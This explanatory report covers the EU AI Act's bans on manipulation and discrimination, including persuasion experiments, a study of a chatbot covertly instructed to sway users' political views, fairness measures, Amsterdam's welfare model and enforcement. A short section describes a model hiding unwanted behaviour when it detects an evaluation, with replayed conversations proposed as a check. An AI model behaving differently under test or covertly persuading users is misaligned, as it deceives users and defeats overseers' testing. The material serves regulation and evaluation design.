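Recent experiments on persuasion show how much a chatbot can influence people under favourable conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in written conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

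| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Even so, the gap between them and the AI disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

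Speed and length seem to matter because they let the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at recognising falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

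A provider testing its chatbot for deceptive techniques needs to check the chatbot's claims, because it will learn little from asking users whether the chatbot was honest.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence. The canvassers increased it by about 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for years. The effect therefore extends to what people do with real money, at least in small amounts.

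When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

These results mainly affect what a provider should foresee. A company that gives a chatbot a sales target can't reasonably assume that it will have less influence than a human salesperson. The results don't show that the AI manipulated anyone, because honest arguments also change minds, and the legal test doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person.

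### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In those experiments, everyone outside the control groups had a conversation with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

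| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary. The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant, and the change of 1 percentage point could easily be due to chance.

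One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% still hadn't seen it. They estimated the effect on those who had received at least one persuasive conversation by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who had one:

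0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Even this is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, versus 212 in the open one.

The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. They therefore looked separately at people who had given the covert chatbot a chance to mention the policy in the 24 hours before the final survey. The effect was larger in this group, at about 0.10, but still far below 0.36.

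On average, people with the covert version were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased or to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This gives companies a commercial reason not to try covert political persuasion, though the differences were little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that a hidden political instruction has little effect in everyday use. But the result can't be assumed to hold for every chatbot. People discuss purchases with a shopping assistant in nearly every conversation and tell a companion app about their feelings every day, so a hidden instruction on those subjects would often be relevant. Velez and colleagues also told their assistant to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, not its training.

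### When a prompt looks like a test

A model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that hides unwanted behaviour during evaluation. Such a system is harder to detect because good benchmark results could show only that it recognises benchmarks.

One remedy is to use prompts from real life. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations with the covert instructions added, to see how often the assistant would bring up basic income. The replays predicted later behaviour fairly well. The third of participants with the most predicted openings for bringing it up later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest.

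A provider could replay conversations in the same way, with its users' permission, and compare the results with its benchmark scores. If the model manipulated people much more often in the replays, those scores would be unreliable. Checking a sample of conversations after release would help too, since even a replay may differ from real use in ways a model can detect.

### Three measures of discrimination

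A scoring system produces a decision about each person, so testers can count how those decisions fall on different groups. Three common measures are:

- **Selection rate:** the share of a group that the system selects.
- **False positive rate:** the share of the group's innocent members that it selects.
- **Precision:** the share of the selected people who really did what the system was looking for.

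The earlier fraud example shows how much the choice can matter. Groups A and B each have 10,000 benefit claimants, of whom 500 commit fraud and 9,500 are honest. Inspectors check 1,000 people in A and 3,000 in B, at random within each group.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10% | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 950 ÷ 9,500 = 10% | 2,850 ÷ 9,500 = 30% |
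| Precision | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | 150 ÷ 3,000 = 5% |

The agency treats B three times as harshly as A by the first two measures, but equally by precision. This is because the inspectors choose at random, so they find fraud at each group's true rate however many people they check. They could check 1% of A and 99% of B, and precision would still be about 5% in both.

The agency could easily remove this gap. If it checked 2,000 people in each group, all three measures would be equal.

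The false positive rate is the hardest of the three to measure. An agency knows whom it selected and what it found, but to count all the innocent people, it also needs to know how many of those it didn't select were innocent. It can estimate that number only by checking a random sample of them.

### Why the measures conflict

When groups actually differ in how often they break the rules, equalising one measure usually makes another unequal. Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 people each, and 10% of C and 20% of D commit fraud. A model finds 60% of the fraudsters in each group, and half of the people it selects in each group are guilty.

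| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds found | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people selected | 60 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 12% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% |

The model is equally reliable for both groups, yet an honest person in D is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The following formula shows why:

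false positive rate = share of frauds found × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Here p is the share of the group that commits fraud. If the model finds the same share of frauds and has the same precision in both groups, only p can differ, and the group with the higher p has the higher false positive rate. The agency could lower the false positive rate in D to 6.7% by selecting 53 honest people there instead of 120. But if it still found 120 frauds there, its precision in D would rise to 69% while staying at 50% in C.

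A perfect model would avoid the conflict between precision and the false positive rate because it would select no innocent people. For other models, this conflict makes equality on every measure mathematically impossible, but it doesn't justify every gap, since a poor model can sometimes be improved on several measures at once.

It is often uncertain whether the groups differ at all. Uneven checks distort the records, so a conflict between measures may come from the records rather than from people's behaviour.

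### From a measure to a legal conclusion

No fairness measure is the legal test for discrimination. Meding explains that fundamental rights can't be reduced to numbers and that courts must weigh them case by case. He also warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever measure makes a system look fair. In the fraud example, the agency could publish only the system's precision and announce that it treats both groups identically.

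A court would probably give more weight to the threefold gap in selection. If the agency used a neutral criterion such as district, the gap would be evidence that the criterion puts B at a particular disadvantage, and the agency would have to justify using it. The equal precision would then count against the agency, because checks in B uncover no more fraud per person checked than checks in A. If the agency used group membership itself and the group was defined by ethnic origin, this would be direct discrimination, and the statistics would matter much less.

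The ban on social scoring doesn't depend on a gap between groups either. A benefits agency could select 10% of every ethnic group and still break the ban if it chose them using irrelevant data about their friends.

Testers can guard against fairness hacking by choosing their measures before they see the results, explaining the choice, and publishing the others as well.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

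An organisation must know who belongs to which group to fill in the table for groups A and B. But the General Data Protection Regulation normally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation that has reason under equality law to look for bias may therefore be barred from using the data it needs. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the AI Act's original answer to this conflict.

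Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains that a bank developing a model to decide on mortgages could rely on this exception, but a dating app could not, because dating apps aren't high-risk.

The 2026 amendment extended the exception, through Article 4a, to providers and deployers of any AI system. According to recital 9 of the adopted text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is because deployers can also cause bias, and because bias can arise in systems that aren't high-risk, such as some tools that assess applications for public permits. The exception also applies before the high-risk requirements do, so that providers can start checking their systems early.

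An organisation may still use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, according to the text of Article 4a reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*. It must also protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), control who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them afterwards, according to *Article 10 data and data governance*, a guide on a private legal website.

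According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended such limits in a joint opinion of January 2026, asking that the processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards.

The first condition could exclude some organisations that want to use the exception. The audit of the Dutch student grant checks used statistics about groups of students and never identified anyone's origin. An agency that could get equally useful statistics would probably have no right to ask each student about their origin. Group statistics are less helpful when a tester wants to examine several characteristics together, or to correct a model's bias rather than only measure it.

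An organisation may not have the data even if it has a legal right to use them. People may not want to tell a welfare office their religion so that it can test an algorithm, particularly if they already distrust the office.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, described earlier, is a good test of these methods because the city measured bias, corrected it, and measured it again while the model was in use.

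According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted the system, called Smart Check, to send fewer applicants to investigators and to have a larger share of the investigated applications rejected. It also wanted the system to avoid bias and outperform the city's caseworkers. The model gave each application a risk score, and any application above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

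The original model gave different results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group that seems worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrongly selected people as a share of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
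| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | Dutch |

These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had been labelled as deserving investigation, which is why the measures conflict. Since the labels were partly subjective, the true difference is unknown.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasonably wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. But if the model wrongly selected 15% of each group, then on the figures above it would select 28% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37% of the non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications had been labelled as sound. Equalising the false positive rate would have protected innocent applicants more evenly.

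When the city first tried the model, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model wrongly selected non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones by the chosen measure. In their own decisions, the caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

Reweighting the training data largely removed the bias by nationality on the old applications. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as expected given the conflict between measures.

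In the 2023 pilot, when the model's selections had real consequences for new applicants, the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. The number of investigations also rose, although the aim had been to reduce it, and the city abandoned the model.

In the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Without a control group, the city couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants any better. It could have assigned applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, much as a trial of a chatbot assigns people to different versions.

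The journalists' own audit also shows how outsiders can test a system without seeing personal data. They designed the tests, and the city ran them on its records and returned only totals for each group. This took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But an arrangement like this could suit Article 4a, since the sensitive data never leave the organisation.

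Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, had hoped it would make the system more efficient and less biased, according to the Pulitzer Center. A critic quoted in the same article saw "very fundamental" problems that nobody could fix. The pilot gives a city good reason to distrust a fairness result based only on old applications, though it doesn't prove that every such model will fail.

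## Who is responsible and how the bans are enforced

Rotterdam built its welfare-fraud model with a consultancy, and many companies run their chatbots on somebody else's model. If such a system breaks Article 5, the organisation that supplied it and the one that used it may both be responsible, each for the measures it was best placed to take.

### What providers and deployers must do

A provider must not release an AI system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a banned way. In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission also expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards. Providers need to address only behaviour and misuse that they can reasonably foresee, using measures that are feasible and proportionate. For a general-purpose chatbot, these measures include safe design, technical safeguards, user controls and clear instructions.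 The provider should also forbid banned practices in its terms of use. Deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass its safeguards.

Some banned uses are harder for a provider to prevent than others. A chatbot's provider can test whether it manipulates people, but a company that sells emotion-recognition software often can't know whether a customer will use it on shoppers, which Article 5 allows, or on staff, which it usually bans. When a ban depends on the specific purpose a system is used for, the European Commission accepts that the provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and contractual limits (paragraph 41). The provider should still act if it learns of misuse, for instance from a complaint. It may check whether customers respect the limits, but it should not monitor everything they do.

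In the earlier example of the lender whose chatbot, "Emma", pushed loans on people in debt, the lender wrote the instructions and chose the customers. It is responsible as a deployer, and probably also as a provider if it built Emma on a licensed model and launched the chatbot under its own name. The company that supplied the chatbot would be in a weak position if its product readily followed instructions to deceive people about loans. Its position would be much stronger if the lender had disguised those instructions to get past a working safeguard. If the company supplied only a model, Article 5 might not apply to it, because the bans cover AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

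### Records that show precautions

Article 5 doesn't require companies to keep any particular records. But precautions can affect whether a practice is banned, and a company that wrote nothing down will struggle to prove that it took them. The records in this table are suggestions based on the cases described earlier.

| Stage | Useful records | What they could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The goal, the alternatives considered and the reason for each input | The goal was not to distort behaviour, and the data in a score are relevant to its purpose |
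| Training | Data sources, the definition of the reward, and tests comparing each version with the last | The company looked for manipulation and bias and acted on what it found |
| Deployment | Every system prompt with its dates, the customers targeted, and contractual limits on use | Who made the change that led to the harm |
| Post-market | Complaints, later test results, and how quickly the company corrected each problem | The company acted once it knew |

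Such records help a company most under the ban on harmful manipulation, where foresight and precautions matter. They also help it justify a score under the ban on social scoring. Even if the company has broken a ban, the records may reduce its fine, because Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, which safeguards it had, and what it did to limit the damage.

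An employer that tests emotion recognition software on its staff can't use careful records of the tests as a defence, because the ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't depend on harm. The records would instead be evidence that the employer broke the ban.

Records can also count against a company. If a test shows that a chatbot makes lonely users dependent and the company then releases it unchanged, the test report is evidence that the company knew about the dependence. Keeping every conversation would also be a problem, because data protection law limits how long companies may store personal data. Test results and old versions of the prompts are usually less sensitive than conversations.

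### Complaints and national authorities

National market surveillance authorities handle most cases. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain, even if the system has not affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Anyone seeking compensation must rely on EU or national liability law.

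Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the procedure for a system that presents a risk:

1. The authority evaluates the system, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
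3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other countries.
4. Authorities in other countries and the Commission have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within 60 days of the notification. If it upholds the measure, every EU country must restrict the system.

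In cases that don't involve Article 5, the last two periods are three months and six months. A company can change a chatbot's instructions within 15 working days, but it may not be able to correct years of skewed fraud records in that time, so it might have to withdraw the system.

Equality bodies investigating discrimination may need documents that only the company has. Article 77 lets them obtain documentation on high-risk systems, and ask for a technical test if the documentation isn't enough. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to send these requests to the market surveillance authority, but they keep any power under other laws to ask companies directly, according to recital 36 of the amendment. Some banned systems aren't high-risk, however. For example, a letting agency that rejected tenants because of their shopping habits could break the ban on social scoring, but Article 77 probably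 wouldn't help an equality body investigate it.

### Fines

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. The two bans on sexual imagery carry the same maximum, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) sets the limit at the lower of the two amounts. A companion app maker with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, although losing its product might cost it far more. The amendment also provides tailored limits for somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

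Each country decides whether and to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. This matters for discrimination because the welfare and student grant systems described earlier all belonged to public bodies. In a country that exempts them from fines, authorities could order a city to stop using a banned scoring system but could not fine it. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

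### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had sole responsibility for some AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Orrick describes two groups of these systems, those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group and those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

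| System suspected of breaking Article 5 | Authority that would probably handle the case |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A companion app built on another company's model | National authority |
| A city's welfare-fraud score | National authority |

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and order it to preserve data. It can impose the same fines as national authorities. It can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, so a company that takes in €10 million a day could owe €500,000 a day. It can instead close a case by making a company's promises legally binding. It must publish its decisions to penalise a company or make its promises binding, and companies can challenge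 a fine before the Court of Justice.

The AI Office normally has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement is continuing, the five years start when it ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules from October 2026, each of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years.

One central authority should produce more consistent decisions about products that people use in every EU country, but it can also delay enforcement. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of manipulation has to ask the AI Office to act. Under recital 34 of the amendment, the AI Office should tell the authority within four months whether it will act.

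### When each part took effect

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking the bans; the deadline for countries to name their authorities; duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's own rules on complaints and on dealing with risky systems; the AI Office's powers over AI systems; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
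| 2 December 2026 | The two bans on sexual imagery |

During the first six months, nobody could impose a fine under the Act, but the European Commission considered that people could already ask national courts to enforce the bans. In the following year, fines were possible, but the right to complain under Article 85 and the procedure set out above did not yet apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendment did not suspend or delay any existing ban.

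### Enforcement as of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there was no publicly known decision or fine under Article 5 for manipulation or discrimination, and no publicly known formal investigation by a market surveillance authority or the AI Office. The closest case is the Italian data protection authority's warning about Myndoor's stress-detection plug-in, which concerned only a possible breach.

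One reason is that many countries were late in naming their authorities. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. 高 (2026) reports this figure in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's think tank. EU legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements.

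There is no simple way to count the authorities that now work in practice, since naming one in a law doesn't mean that it has staff and procedures. The position in three countries shows the variation:

- **Germany** has had an implementing law since 29 July 2026. It gives the Bundesnetzagentur the central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).
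- **Italy** named its digital and cybersecurity agencies as the main authorities in Law 132 of September 2025.
- **Denmark** had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints in early August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). However, a Danish law of May 2025 had already named authorities for the bans, so the gap may concern only the transparency rules that started to apply that month.

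EU countries shared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office has a complaint form for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but few staff for its range of tasks. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendment, the Commission will give the AI Office adequate resources.

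The office's most visible work so far has been on other risks. In November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU. Manipulation may get more attention later. In the same month, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice.

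The absence of cases is weak evidence of how many banned systems are in use. Authorities have had little time to bring cases, and manipulation in private conversations is hard for outsiders to notice. Some companies may also have changed or withdrawn products to avoid a case, and those changes might not be public.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

Independently of Article 5, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

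The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet this duty. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every such provider must examine, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Somebody could use a model to persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few powerful decision-makers, and so change what they believe or do. The Commission mentioned this risk again when it presented its enforcement team in July 2026, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

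Under the Code, a provider decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. It then evaluates the model, adds safeguards if necessary, and sends the AI Office a report. After release, it has to keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

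The systemic-risk duty and the Article 5 ban cover different problems. A companion app that isolates a few hundred users from their families is probably not a systemic risk, but it could violate Article 5. A model that is unusually good at tailoring political messages may be a systemic risk before it has changed anyone's mind, but Article 5 would apply only if a banned technique were used and significant harm were likely.

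The maximum fine for neglecting systemic risks is also lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. This worry is reasonable for manipulation in particular, because test results depend heavily on which people, subjects and techniques the provider chooses to test.

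### Laws that apply without significant harm

The other main laws that protect users don't require significant harm, but each has its own conditions.

| Law | What must be shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to affect a commercial decision | A virtual partner pleads with a user not to cancel her subscription |
| Data protection law | Unlawful, unfair or unexplained use of personal data | An app stores intimate conversations without a valid legal basis |
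| Digital Services Act | A deceptive interface on an online platform, or a very large service's failure to manage its systemic risks | A platform hides the button for leaving |
| Equality law | Less favourable treatment, or an unjustified disadvantage, linked to a protected characteristic | A welfare score selects more migrants because of their language |

The Italian data protection authority has used the second of these laws against Luka, the American company behind Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. On 10 April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, had not informed users properly, and had no age checks although it claimed to exclude children. The age checks that Luka added later were also inadequate.

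The authority didn't have to prove that Replika had distorted anyone's decisions or caused serious harm, which would have been much harder. But the fine addressed a different problem, so a company could correct its privacy notice and check its users' ages properly while its chatbot still made adults feel guilty for saying goodbye.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function and pay for independent audits, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as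 the Commission supervises the service. One is presumably how far the duties extend to a long personal conversation in which the user never searches for anything.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law to tackle unfair practices online, as it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The proposed law would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from which the AI Act took the idea of material distortion, with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country.

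According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the act would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the current rule on dark patterns, it would cover any trader with an online interface, including the maker of a standalone companion app. It would apply even without significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU.

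The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Besides age, disability and credulity, it refers to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. That could cover bereavement and perhaps severe loneliness, which the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves out.

The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article covers only advertising that targets minors through profiling or uses sensitive data. A lender could still aim advertisements at people in debt unless another rule prevented it.

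It is also unclear how well the proposal suits chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but question its scope and coherence, and leave open whether it would protect consumers well from AI agents. As with the Digital Services Act, a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are part of an "interface".

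The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the text may change considerably. As drafted, it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.
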